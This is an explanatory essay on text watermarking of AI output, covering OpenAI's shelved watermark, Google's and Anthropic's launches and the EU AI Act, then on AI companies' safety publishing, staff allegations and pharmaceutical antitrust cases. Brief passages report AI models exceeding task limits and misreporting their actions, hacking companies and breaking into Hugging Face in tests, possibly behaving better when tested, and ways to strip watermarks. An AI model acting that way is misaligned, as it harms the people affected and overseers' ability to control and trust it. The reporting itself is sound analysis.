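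Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who took leave to work at OpenAI, devised an early watermarking method in autumn 2022. The developer keeps a secret key. For each possible next word, a formula turns the key, the last few words of the text and the possible word into a number r between 0 and 1. These numbers are pseudorandom, meaning they look random to anyone without the key. The software then calculates r^(1/p) for each possible word, where p is the probability the model gives it, and picks the word with the highest result.

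Suppose the text so far is "The soup was too" and the model is considering three words:

| Candidate | Probability p | Pseudorandom number r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| salty | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| thin | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.03 |

The software writes "salty". After different preceding words, the three candidates would get different numbers and another might be chosen. The exponent penalizes unlikely words just enough that a word with a probability of 0.6 is still chosen 60% of the time over many contexts. Fu (2024) explains in *Theory Proofs for Aaronson's LLM Water Mark Method* that the rule is essentially the Gumbel-max trick, a standard way of drawing from a probability distribution.

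To check a text, someone with the key recalculates r for each word and adds up the values of ln(1/(1 − r)). "Salty" scores 2.30, and "hot" would have scored 0.69. Words that a person chose without the key score 1 on average. Watermarked words score higher on average because the software tends to pick words with high values of r. The detector needs only the text and the key, not the user's original request.

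The signal is strongest where several next words are plausible. If two words are equally likely, the watermarked word scores 1.5 on average, compared with 1 for unmarked text. The average falls to 1 when only one word is possible, as after "2 + 2 =".

Short texts are therefore hard to check. If a quarter of the words in a 200-word text were even choices between two options and the rest involved no choice, the text would score about 225 with the watermark and 200 without it, give or take about 14. A threshold strict enough to flag only 1% of unmarked texts would catch about a quarter of the marked ones. For similar texts of 800 words, a threshold with the same error rate would catch nearly nine in ten.

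Another family of watermarks changes the probabilities themselves. *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* (2024) describes a method that makes a secret set of "green" words more likely. The detector counts green words and applies a standard statistical test, which Goldwasser sets out in *Watermarking Notes*. If half of all words are green, 200 words of ordinary text should contain about 100 green words, so 120 would be suspicious. This method distorts the text, although the right settings can keep the loss of quality small. People who object to watermarks sometimes assume they all work this way.

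### What OpenAI knew by 2023

Aaronson recalls in *Theory and AI Alignment* that he devised the method before ChatGPT came out. An OpenAI engineer, Hendrik Kirchner, built the prototype. In a late 2022 talk, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, Aaronson said a few hundred tokens seemed enough for a reasonable signal. He thought a watermark could make it harder to cheat on essays, flood websites with propaganda or imitate someone's writing to incriminate them, since all involve hiding the AI's role.

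He also described the main weakness, which was that a user could remove the signal by having another AI paraphrase the text. Inserting or deleting a few words would leave most of the signal in place. OpenAI could instead have stored everything its models wrote and searched the database later, but that would have made it difficult to answer questions about one text without revealing how other people used the product.

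Aaronson hoped that OpenAI would include the watermark in future models. He suggested that if it was cheap and didn't hurt quality, it might become an industry standard that every responsible company would adopt.

The results of two surveys that OpenAI ran in April 2023 became public when the Wall Street Journal obtained internal documents. Willison (2024) quotes the main findings. People worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. Among ChatGPT users, 69% believed that technology for detecting cheating would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't.

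The 30% figure probably overstates the loss, because people often don't do what they tell a survey they will do. People can also use ChatGPT less without leaving it. If 30% of users each cut their use by a tenth, total use would fall by 3%. Even a 3% loss would matter to a company trying to grow quickly.

Users can't see a watermark, so an ordinary A/B test, run without telling them, would mainly have shown whether the watermark made the answers worse. It wouldn't have measured the loss that OpenAI asked about, which would come from users knowing that someone could identify their text.

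The Wall Street Journal also reported that internal documents described the watermark as 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough new text. Almost any working watermark becomes reliable if the text is long enough, and the figure doesn't show how well the method would have worked on a short homework answer or after heavy editing. OpenAI had also found that watermarking didn't affect the quality of ChatGPT's writing, according to *Openai chatgpt text watermark cheat detection tool*, a summary of the Journal's report.

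OpenAI had reason to be wary of unreliable detectors. In July 2023 it withdrew its classifier for recognising AI writing without a watermark because of low accuracy. TechSpot also mentions a March 2023 study by five University of Maryland computer scientists, who concluded that no method could reliably detect AI text in practice.

### OpenAI's public explanation

When the Journal's report appeared in August 2024, the watermark had been ready for about a year and OpenAI's staff were divided over whether to release it. The company responded by updating *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) to confirm that it had a text watermark and was still considering it.

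OpenAI wrote that its watermarking method was highly accurate and could survive local changes such as paraphrasing. But a user could defeat it by translating the text, rewording it with another model, or asking ChatGPT to put a special character between all the words and then deleting the characters. Inserting characters works because the detector looks for patterns in sequences of words, and the extra characters change those sequences while ChatGPT is writing.

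These are good reasons not to rely on a watermark to stop a propaganda campaign. They matter less when a student copies an answer without changing it. Even a watermark that catches only careless users makes cheating a little more work for the rest.

OpenAI's second concern was that the watermark could stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in English as a second language. Even when the detector correctly identified ChatGPT's help, teachers or employers might treat legitimate help as cheating. This concern is serious, but it is mainly a reason to control who can use the detector and to explain what a positive result means.

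OpenAI was worried about false positives too, because even a low rate would produce many of them if people checked enormous amounts of text. The company was therefore also studying metadata, which is information attached to a file and cryptographically signed by the developer. Signed metadata produces no false positives, but it is lost when someone copies the text into a new document.

OpenAI also said it had put images, video and audio first because people widely considered them riskier than text. The update doesn't mention the possible loss of users.

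Two years later, Aaronson gave a different account of the decision in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*. He wrote that OpenAI's leaders decided against the watermark because they were "worried mostly about risks to the product". The main risk was that customers would dislike the watermark and leave for a rival that didn't mark its text.

### Google used a similar method

Google DeepMind developed a watermark called SynthID-Text, which Google added to its Gemini chatbot. It chooses each word through a kind of knockout tournament. The software draws several candidates using the model's usual probabilities, and the same word can be drawn more than once. It then pairs the candidates, and the one with the higher pseudorandom number in each pair advances to the next round, which uses a new set of numbers. Likely words still win most often because they appear more often among the candidates.

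Google tested whether its watermark affected quality by adding it to some of Gemini's answers and comparing users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Across nearly 20 million responses, there was no statistically significant difference in ratings between marked and unmarked answers, according to Google DeepMind's 2024 paper in Nature. In a separate study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side also saw no difference in quality.

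This is strong evidence that the watermark didn't make ordinary conversations noticeably worse, but it doesn't measure losses from how customers react when they learn a product has a watermark, which OpenAI had asked its users about.

In October 2024, Google DeepMind released its text watermarking code, which let other developers mark their text without inventing a method or asking Google's permission.

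Paraphrasing and translation can defeat SynthID-Text too, so the weaknesses OpenAI described didn't stop Google from using a watermark. But Google probably had less to lose, because it earns most of its money from advertising rather than chatbot subscriptions. It also heavily restricted who could check for the watermark. Aaronson complains that this made the watermark of little use to academics who wanted to know whether their students were cheating. He sends them to Pangram, a commercial detector that recognises the typical style of AI writing.

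Students have little reason to switch chatbots to avoid a watermark that teachers can't check. Google could therefore watermark Gemini's text without most of the commercial risk, but it also gave up much of the benefit.

### The European law

Willison argued in 2024 that watermarking made little sense for one company in a competitive market. People determined to cheat could use another model, so the company would lose customers without preventing much cheating. A law that applies to every developer reduces this problem. Aaronson had hoped that California would pass one, but the state required marks only for audio and visual content, not text.

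The European Union went further with Article 50 of its AI Act, which applies from 2 August 2026. Its second paragraph requires companies that provide AI systems to make sure the systems' output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The exceptions include systems that only make minor edits.

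The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*. A developer with sales of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million, so a company that fears losing a few per cent of its users has to weigh that loss against the possible fine.

The law doesn't name a particular technique. A voluntary code of practice gives companies a recognised way to comply, and those that sign and follow it are presumed to be meeting their obligations. OpenAI announced its support on 11 June 2026, after the code was published, in *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026). Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic also signed. The code makes an exception for very short text, according to the Australian Computer Society.

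The law can't remove the competition entirely. Anyone can run an open model at home and use it to paraphrase marked text, even if that model is weaker than the one that wrote the original. Aaronson also cites a theoretical result by Barak and colleagues suggesting that, under plausible assumptions, no text watermark can withstand every attack.

### Anthropic marks text worldwide

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it would watermark Claude's text. New models would carry the watermark from launch, and older ones would get it over the following months. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the method as a version of SynthID-Text and gives the EU law as the reason for adopting it.

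Anthropic applied the watermark worldwide because it didn't yet have a durable way to limit it to one region. This could lead to losses in countries where rivals can still sell unmarked text. The company said it would keep evaluating other approaches, so worldwide watermarking may not be permanent.

Anthropic reported that its internal tests found no effect from the watermark on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's answers. The watermark adds no tokens and barely affects speed, so the company has little reason to leave it out because of computing costs. It is sparser in factual passages and code, where fewer words are interchangeable. If Claude only corrects the grammar of a person's essay, it may change too few words for the watermark to be detectable.

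Some customers objected anyway. Gruber (2026), who writes a well-known blog about Apple, argued in *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* that a writing tool shouldn't sacrifice any clarity or meaning to hide clues about where its text came from. Aaronson replied that the watermark doesn't replace a better original, because the model's answer was already one random choice among many equally good ones.

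Aaronson's reply is correct about how this type of watermark works. But customers who wrongly believe that a watermark makes the writing worse may still leave, so OpenAI's fear of losing users could have been reasonable even though the watermark didn't make the text worse. Gruber's objection shows that some people dislike the idea, but it doesn't show how many would cancel a subscription over it.

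There is also some evidence that watermarks cause problems when models act as agents, carrying out tasks by using other software. Lasso Security's *The Provenance Tax* reports tests of SynthID-Text on six models in this role. The watermark changed whether agents used their tools correctly and made them less likely to refuse malicious instructions hidden in material they were processing. On some models, it changed behaviour more than adjusting the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are.

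A watermark can preserve the probabilities on average and still affect a particular task. With a fixed key, the same few preceding words always produce the same numbers, so the watermark could repeatedly favour the same next word after a phrase that an agent writes often. Lasso sells security products for AI agents, so it has an interest in finding such problems. Its results are a reason to test watermarks on agents separately, but they don't contradict Google's finding about conversations.

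### OpenAI's limited launch

OpenAI announced its own watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, it called text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". OpenAI would begin marking text from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex over the following weeks, but only for eligible users in the EU. Developers anywhere who build on OpenAI's models could opt in. The rollout was still under way on 6 November, according to Timewell (2026).

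OpenAI was much quicker to mark images and audio than text. It began adding signed metadata to images in 2024. According to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), it added Google's SynthID watermark to images in May 2026 and to audio in July. Anyone can use OpenAI's website to check an image or audio file for these marks.

Only researchers and expert organisations whose applications are approved can use the text detector. It shows whether a passage contains an OpenAI watermark but doesn't identify the user or reveal the conversation. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, notes that a newsroom might qualify, but that an ordinary teacher can't just paste in an essay. OpenAI said it restricted access partly because of the risk of errors.

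The error rates make this caution understandable. OpenAI set the detector to a target false-alarm rate of 1% on unmarked texts. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that, at this setting, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of those twice as long. It did substantially worse on mathematics, which allows less choice of words.

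Suppose a university checks 1,000 short psychology essays, of which ChatGPT wrote 100. At these rates, the detector would flag 80 of the 100 and wrongly flag 9 of the other 900. If the students who used ChatGPT changed a quarter of the words before submitting, and detection fell to 17%, the detector would flag only 17 of their essays. About a third of all the flagged essays would then be from students who hadn't used ChatGPT.

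Moderate editing can do this much damage because each changed word also affects the scores of the words after it. In a scheme that scores each word using the four before it, a word keeps its original score only if all five are unchanged. Random changes to 2% of the words would leave about 90% of the scores intact, while changes to 25% would leave only about 24%. A watermark can therefore survive light editing and mostly disappear after heavier editing, though the percentages would differ if TextGrain uses a different number of preceding words.

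OpenAI said textGrain matched or exceeded the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text, and published benchmark results for watermarked and unwatermarked answers. Google's live test is still better evidence about quality in everyday use, because it relied on ratings from people using the product for their own purposes.

### Whether OpenAI shelved the watermark for commercial reasons

OpenAI's watermark was useful but not reliable enough to prove cheating. It could identify long passages copied directly from ChatGPT, but people could evade it by paraphrasing. The detection rates from 2026 support OpenAI's technical objections more than the 99.9% figure does, but they come from a newer system, so they can't show exactly how well the 2023 version would have performed.

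OpenAI knew the method's strengths and weaknesses. Its engineer had built and tested the prototype, and its documents recorded high accuracy when there was enough text. Aaronson described the basic method publicly in 2022 while still working at OpenAI, so the company hadn't buried it. He later wrote that he was to blame for never publishing a paper about it. But the public learned of the company's survey results and the claim of 99.9% effectiveness only through the Journal.

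There is direct evidence that expected commercial loss influenced the decision. OpenAI asked its users what they would do if a rival had no watermark, and Aaronson, who designed the method, says the leaders worried most about this kind of loss. He is well informed, but he wanted OpenAI to use the method and doesn't explain how he learned what the leaders thought. OpenAI's stated reasons were plausible and became more so when it published its test results.

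The commercial and technical explanations also support each other. A watermark that is easy to remove prevents less harm, so a smaller loss of users is enough to make it seem not worth having. Even if OpenAI's leaders sincerely believed that the benefits were modest, they might still have used the watermark if it would not have lost them any customers.

The launch in Europe shows that the technical problems weren't prohibitive. OpenAI released a watermark in 2026 even though it still had the main weakness the company had described in 2024. The law is the most obvious reason for the change. Limiting the launch to the EU is consistent with a fear of losing customers elsewhere, but a company that considered watermarks ineffective or unfair would also use them only where it had to.

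Google's use of a similar method suggests that OpenAI might have marked ChatGPT's text earlier if it hadn't expected to lose users. This is particularly so if it could have restricted access to the detector. OpenAI's treatment of images also suggests this, although text is easier to alter and has more legitimate uses that people may want to keep private. OpenAI probably shelved the watermark partly for commercial reasons, and it would probably have used some version of it sooner if its main rivals had done the same.

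Google now watermarks Gemini's text and Anthropic watermarks Claude's worldwide, which leaves ChatGPT as the unmarked alternative for customers outside the EU. OpenAI has not said whether it will make textGrain the default everywhere.

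## Reports from inside AI companies and the record of published research

Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's watermark came from leaked documents and from Aaronson, who had worked on it. Few safety techniques have such well-informed sources. But companies publish safety research, and anyone can count the papers. If a company rarely publishes on a topic that could hurt its sales, it may be avoiding the topic or hiding what it found.

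### Which safety research companies publish

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a large preprint server for research that could help prevent large-scale accidents or misuse, then read the titles and abstracts to put each paper in the category that fitted it best. They also considered what a company would gain from each kind of work, including whether it would make the product more useful.

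| Area | Papers | Would it make the product more useful? |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | Yes, directly |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 19 | Indirectly |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Yes, in high-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Somewhat |
| Tendencies to seek power | 3 | No, it could limit the model |
| Honesty | 3 | Yes |
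| Safety by design (alternatives to current training methods) | 2 | Unlikely |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Only by allowing wider use |
| Model organisms (models trained to misbehave, for study) | 1 | Little |
| Safety among several AI systems | 0 | Yes, as agents spread |
| Control of models that may be untrustworthy | 0 | Only by allowing wider use |

The first four areas account for 69 of the 80 papers, and commercial motives partly explain this pattern. Training on human ratings began as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much more helpful, so a company would want it even if it cared nothing about safety. Research on power-seeking could make models less useful, because a model that avoids acquiring resources or pursuing goals persistently may also be worse at tasks such as managing a supply chain.

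The number of papers in each area does not closely match its commercial value. Honest models and agents that cooperate well would be better products, but these two areas had only three papers in total. Interpretability had 19, even though it helps sales only indirectly. Anthropic wrote most of those, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may explain this better than its incentives do.

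Companies have unusually clear reasons to avoid research on model organisms. It could alarm the public, give regulators evidence for new rules, and help someone suing the company show that it knew its products might be unsafe. Liggett's management allegedly had a similar legal fear about its safer cigarette. Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would continue to neglect this area, but the incentives were evidently not strong enough to keep them out. By 2026 all three companies had staff mentoring outside researchers on model organisms and on control, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety.

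The index also includes a newer count, which covers research relevant to extreme risks:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The Future of Life Institute found no such papers from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral.

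Both counts leave out many of the techniques most likely to reduce engagement, such as break reminders. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, looked more closely at products in everyday use. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities had published between January 2020 and March 2025, and searched the titles and abstracts for words such as "addictive" and "misinformation". Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with such high-risk uses and effects. The companies published six papers on topics such as flattery and persuasion, and none on addiction or relationships with chatbots.

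Strauss and colleagues think commercial incentives are one cause, because a company has little reason to publicise harm from its own product. They also blame a belief among safety researchers that catastrophic future risks matter most.

The universities are a useful comparison because they have no chatbot sales to protect. They devoted 6% of their papers to the high-risk areas. About 0.4% of their papers covered flattery, persuasion and similar topics, the same share as the companies', but their share on medicine and misinformation was nearly three times the companies'. Commercial interest may therefore explain some of the gaps, but it probably isn't the main reason there was so little research on addictive chatbots. Universities may have neglected that subject because only the companies have detailed records of how people use their products.

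The search probably missed some work too. OpenAI published its study of heavy ChatGPT users in March 2025, the last month of the period, yet Strauss and colleagues report nothing on addiction or relationships. A larger count, *Whose Safety?* (2026), covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences but doesn't break them down by company, so it can't show what any one developer left out.

### Why a missing paper is hard to interpret

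The simplest explanation for a missing paper is that the company never did the work. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so xAI's lack of papers looks like underinvestment. But Z.ai, which also had no papers, told the institute it has an unpublished internal strategy for extreme risks.

A company may also keep its research secret from rivals. Delaney and colleagues point out that safety research can make a model more capable, which gives competitors a reason to copy the research. A company that withholds a finding for this commercial reason may still use the technique in its own product. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering, even though OpenAI has devoted a lot of computing power to safety checks.

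Some details are better kept from attackers. If a company explained exactly how its filter recognises questions about bioweapons, people could use the explanation to get past it. Delaney and colleagues expect the published record to understate robustness research for this reason. The risk of helping attackers is a weaker reason for keeping quiet about a filter's existence, or about a harm that doesn't involve an attacker, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

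A company may also publish little on a topic because its staff don't want to spend weeks writing a paper, and a search can miss the papers they do write. Delaney and colleagues counted no papers on safety among multiple AI systems, but their criteria excluded relevant DeepMind work such as Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation between agents.

### Findings that staff say companies withheld

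In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), seven current and former scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, and said the aim was to protect the company's lead in AI. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that certain papers had to wait six months and that researchers needed several approvals.

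ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind blocked other papers altogether. Some compared its Gemini models unfavourably with competitors' models. Others revealed vulnerabilities in other companies' systems, and DeepMind worried that publishing those papers would look hostile.

DeepMind told the Financial Times that its new policies preserved researchers' ability to publish. A person close to the company denied that DeepMind blocked papers on security flaws, and said it published them after giving the affected companies a chance to fix the flaws.

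Blocking one of the unfavourable comparisons would count as burying for a commercial reason if the comparison showed that Gemini was less safe, but not if it showed that Gemini was worse at mathematics. In either case, the allegation is about blocking findings, so it doesn't show that DeepMind left a safety technique out of its products.

DeepMind published 11 safety papers in 2024 and 9 in 2025. It published 7 in the first five months of 2026, a rate of about 17 a year, so the rules may have delayed papers more than they stopped them. These counts don't show whether the papers DeepMind approved were less embarrassing than the ones it didn't approve.

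The company was also late with its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that DeepMind had tested the model before release and that the report was "forthcoming", but it hadn't appeared a week later. OpenAI had published its safety report on Deep Research weeks late. Delays of a few weeks could come from haste as easily as from reluctance to share the results.

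OpenAI has faced a related accusation from its economists. Tom Cunningham (not the Cunningham who worked on the study of drug acquisitions) left the company in September 2025. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which draws on WIRED's reporting. At least one other member of the team also left. Anonymous sources told WIRED that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish work on economic harms such as job losses.

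OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to staff that the company should discuss hard subjects, but it was "an actor in the world" and people expected it to take responsibility for outcomes. His message could mean that OpenAI should publish bad news together with a plan to deal with it, or that it should publish less bad news. Withholding a finding about job losses could count as burying it, but the public accounts don't identify a particular withheld finding, and none of them concerns a safety technique.

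### What staff and outside researchers said in 2026

Safety staff had complained about OpenAI's priorities for years. By August 2024, about half of them had left within a few months, and sources said testers had only nine days to check GPT-4o before its launch, according to Fortune (2024). In February 2026, researchers who worked on guardrails at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned within about a week of each other, as Barrett reported in *AI safety shake-up* (2026). Rushed testing can miss faults, but it doesn't show that the company had a remedy and chose not to use it.

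Two resignations that autumn attracted more attention. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). He was criticizing the companies' general conduct, not claiming that they had shelved a particular technique.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Robinson was in a good position to know whether the reports left out important findings, so a specific allegation from him would carry a lot of weight, but a complaint about culture is much harder to check.

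Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said at a briefing on 29 September that models inside the labs may have had little safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed", according to Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026).

Chan didn't point to a specific case, but both companies had already acknowledged such cases. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during an internal test. OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" for that test. Anthropic said that when Claude hacked three companies during testing, it was running without the monitoring and classifiers that Anthropic uses on public versions.

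These safeguards existed and the companies knew they were off, but there is no evidence that the companies were trying to protect sales. A company that wants to learn how much damage a model could do has to test it without the filters that make it refuse. The Future of Life Institute counts access to such unfiltered versions as company support for outside safety research. A fairer criticism is that the companies did not contain the models well enough while the filters were off, and that OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag what its agents were doing.

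According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI also monitors its standard internal coding agents, using one of its most advanced reasoning models at the highest setting. This must take a lot of computing power, and it protects work that customers never see.

In November, Axios published an article about internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic, based on more than 20 interviews. Staff feared that unreleased models were becoming too powerful to use safely and accused managers of putting the race for better AI first, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks*. Others were convinced people could keep control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company won't speed up training and deployment until it is confident enough in their safety.

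This disagreement is mostly about pace. Some of the staff want to pause training, but a pause isn't a technique that the companies have developed and shelved. The staff also worry that models can recognise a test and behave better during it. If they can, it will be harder to show that a company shelved a working technique, because even the company may not know whether the technique works.

### Products and methods that companies did not keep for profit

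Companies have also given up revenue for safety. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model in September 2026 over doubts about whether it stayed within the limits of its task and accurately reported its actions to users. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, welcomed the decision but said such choices shouldn't depend on a company's voluntary process. Another expert, Andrea Baronchelli, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

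The comparison also suggests a commercial reason for the halt. Businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its authority in their accounts, just as drivers don't want a car with bad brakes. The decision shows that OpenAI will delay a launch over a fault that would hurt its customers. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do about a fault that many customers like, such as flattery.

Anthropic's handling of Mythos is stronger evidence. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser, and according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic judged it too consequential to release without robust restrictions. The company released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, to the public in June 2026. Many customers would presumably have paid for the unrestricted model, and most of the people at risk from it were not Anthropic's customers. But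 the company still had its reputation and possible lawsuits to consider.

OpenAI also shelved a planned adult mode for ChatGPT, which would have allowed erotic conversations with verified adults. The feature would probably have increased use, so a company that cared only about engagement would have had a reason to launch it. Here too, OpenAI could have acted out of fear of scandal rather than concern for users.

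Developers have also given rivals safety methods they could have kept, such as Google DeepMind's watermarking code and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). Each company therefore gave a competitor the chance to find embarrassing faults in its products.

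AI companies also pay for outside research. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to a fund for independent alignment research and that a Google DeepMind fund distributes $5 million to $15 million a year. A company determined to suppress safety research would be unlikely to fund researchers it doesn't employ. But these sums are small for such large companies, and few outsiders get deep access to the most advanced models.

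### Why Anthropic loosened its scaling policy

In 2023, Anthropic adopted a responsible scaling policy, which set safety requirements that became stricter as its models became more capable. The company promised to pause training or delay release if it couldn't meet them. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute described this as a pledge to stop building AI that Anthropic couldn't control.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic now commits to delay development as needed only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic explained that the danger depends on what several developers do, and that taking strong precautions alone could be counterproductive.

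The argument has some force. If the most careful developer stops and its customers move to a less careful one, the pause may achieve little. The racing teams in Han and colleagues' model face a similar problem. But every developer can cite the others as a reason not to stop. The promise is also weakest when the race is closest and the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

OpenAI made its promises depend on competitors before Anthropic did. In April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind first said in its framework that it "would" put development on hold, then that it might, and then made no such commitment. Meta replaced an instruction to stop at its most serious risk level with one to continue with safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called this kind of change a "moving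 goalpost".

Anthropic's new policy is weaker in some respects, but it requires an outside review of a risk report on a highly capable model if the published version has significant redactions. Anthropic was open about its reasons, so it didn't bury the change. It didn't shelve a technique either, since the policy was a promise about when to stop. But the change made it easier to release a model before a safeguard is ready, and Anthropic gave competition as a reason.

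### What insiders can and cannot prove

An insider can be the best source on what a company knew. Aaronson and Mold, the scientist who worked on Liggett's cigarette, each named a technique and explained why managers had decided against it. Most of the staff who spoke out in 2026 didn't give these details. Their statements are good evidence that people inside the companies were alarmed, but they don't show whether the companies left any safety technique unused because it threatened revenue.

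Even a specific account can be wrong about why a company dropped a project. The researcher who worked on it may never have seen the budget discussions, and is likely to think the project was promising.

Readers also can't easily tell how common a concern is. If 2% of a company's 5,000 employees think it is reckless, that is 100 people, far more than a reporter needs for an article based on 20 interviews. Satisfied employees have little reason to contact a journalist. Some critics also move to competitors, as Leike did when he left OpenAI for Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded. Such critics may be right, but they now have an interest in how customers compare the two companies.

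Employees who own shares also have a reason not to criticise their company, because they lose money if they damage its reputation. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that people leaving OpenAI had to promise never to criticise it or risk losing equity they had already earned. The terms became public after Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, refused to sign and talked about them, and OpenAI then dropped them. The Future of Life Institute gives Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable marks but says the company undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

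Ordinary confidentiality agreements also distort the evidence. A former employee can usually say that a company's culture is broken without revealing a trade secret. It is much riskier to describe an unreleased filter, its test results and the meeting at which managers rejected it, even where whistleblower laws protect some disclosures. Former employees would therefore tend to make general complaints even if they knew of a specific technique that their company had shelved.

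## What disclosure rules and antitrust enforcement have detected

Authorities and courts can demand the test results and meeting notes that a former employee can't safely describe, but they need a reason to ask for them. In most known cases, someone with a stake provided that reason, such as a losing bidder, a cartel member or an injured customer. Disclosure rules don't depend on such a person coming forward, but so far they have mostly required companies to report harms and have revealed much less about remedies that companies left unused.

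### The Questcor case

One of the clearest American cases concerns a drug that was cheaper, rather than safer, than its competitor. Questcor sold Acthar, a treatment for a rare seizure disorder in infants and the only drug of its kind in the United States. Doctors in Europe and Canada used Synacthen Depot, a synthetic version that cost far less. In June 2013, Questcor bought the US rights to Synacthen from Novartis. According to the FTC, it outbid several companies that planned to develop Synacthen and sell it well below the price of Acthar, which rose from $40 a vial in 2001 to more than $34,000.

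In January 2017, the FTC and five states accused Questcor of illegally protecting its monopoly. Its new owner, Mallinckrodt, agreed to pay $100 million and to license Synacthen to another developer for two diseases. Mallinckrodt continued to "strongly disagree" with the allegations, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Mallinckrodt and FTC Resolve Questcor Matter*.

Outsiders had unusually good evidence that someone else would have developed Synacthen, because other companies had bid for it and doctors abroad were already using it. The dispute had also been public for three years, since Retrophin, one of the losing bidders, sued Questcor in January 2014.

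BioWorld calculated that the payment equalled about 35 days of Acthar sales. That looks small for a company accused of protecting a monopoly, although a rival would have needed years of trials and regulatory approval before taking any of those sales. The settlement also required the company to notify the FTC before buying the US rights to any similar drug.

### Deals below the reporting thresholds

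Without such an order, American buyers generally didn't have to report a deal worth $126.4 million or less in 2025. The authorities can still challenge an unreported deal afterwards, but by then the buyer may have dismissed the staff and ended the project. Buccirossi and colleagues cite Wollmann's research on what happened after the United States raised its reporting threshold. Pharmaceuticals were among the five industries with the most exempt mergers between competitors.

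The European Commission's merger review thresholds depend on the companies' sales, so the purchase of a start-up with no product on the market can fall below them whatever the price. Commission staff found pharmaceutical deals that escaped review this way, even though the companies had overlapping drug projects and the buyers seemed willing to pay a lot.

The Commission tried to close this gap with Article 22 of the EU's merger rules, which lets member states refer deals to it. It began accepting referrals from countries that couldn't have reviewed the deals themselves, which Squire Patton Boggs' *Illumina/Grail* describes as an attempt to reach killer acquisitions. The test case was Illumina's purchase of Grail, which was developing a blood test for cancer and had no sales in Europe. The Commission prohibited the deal in 2022.

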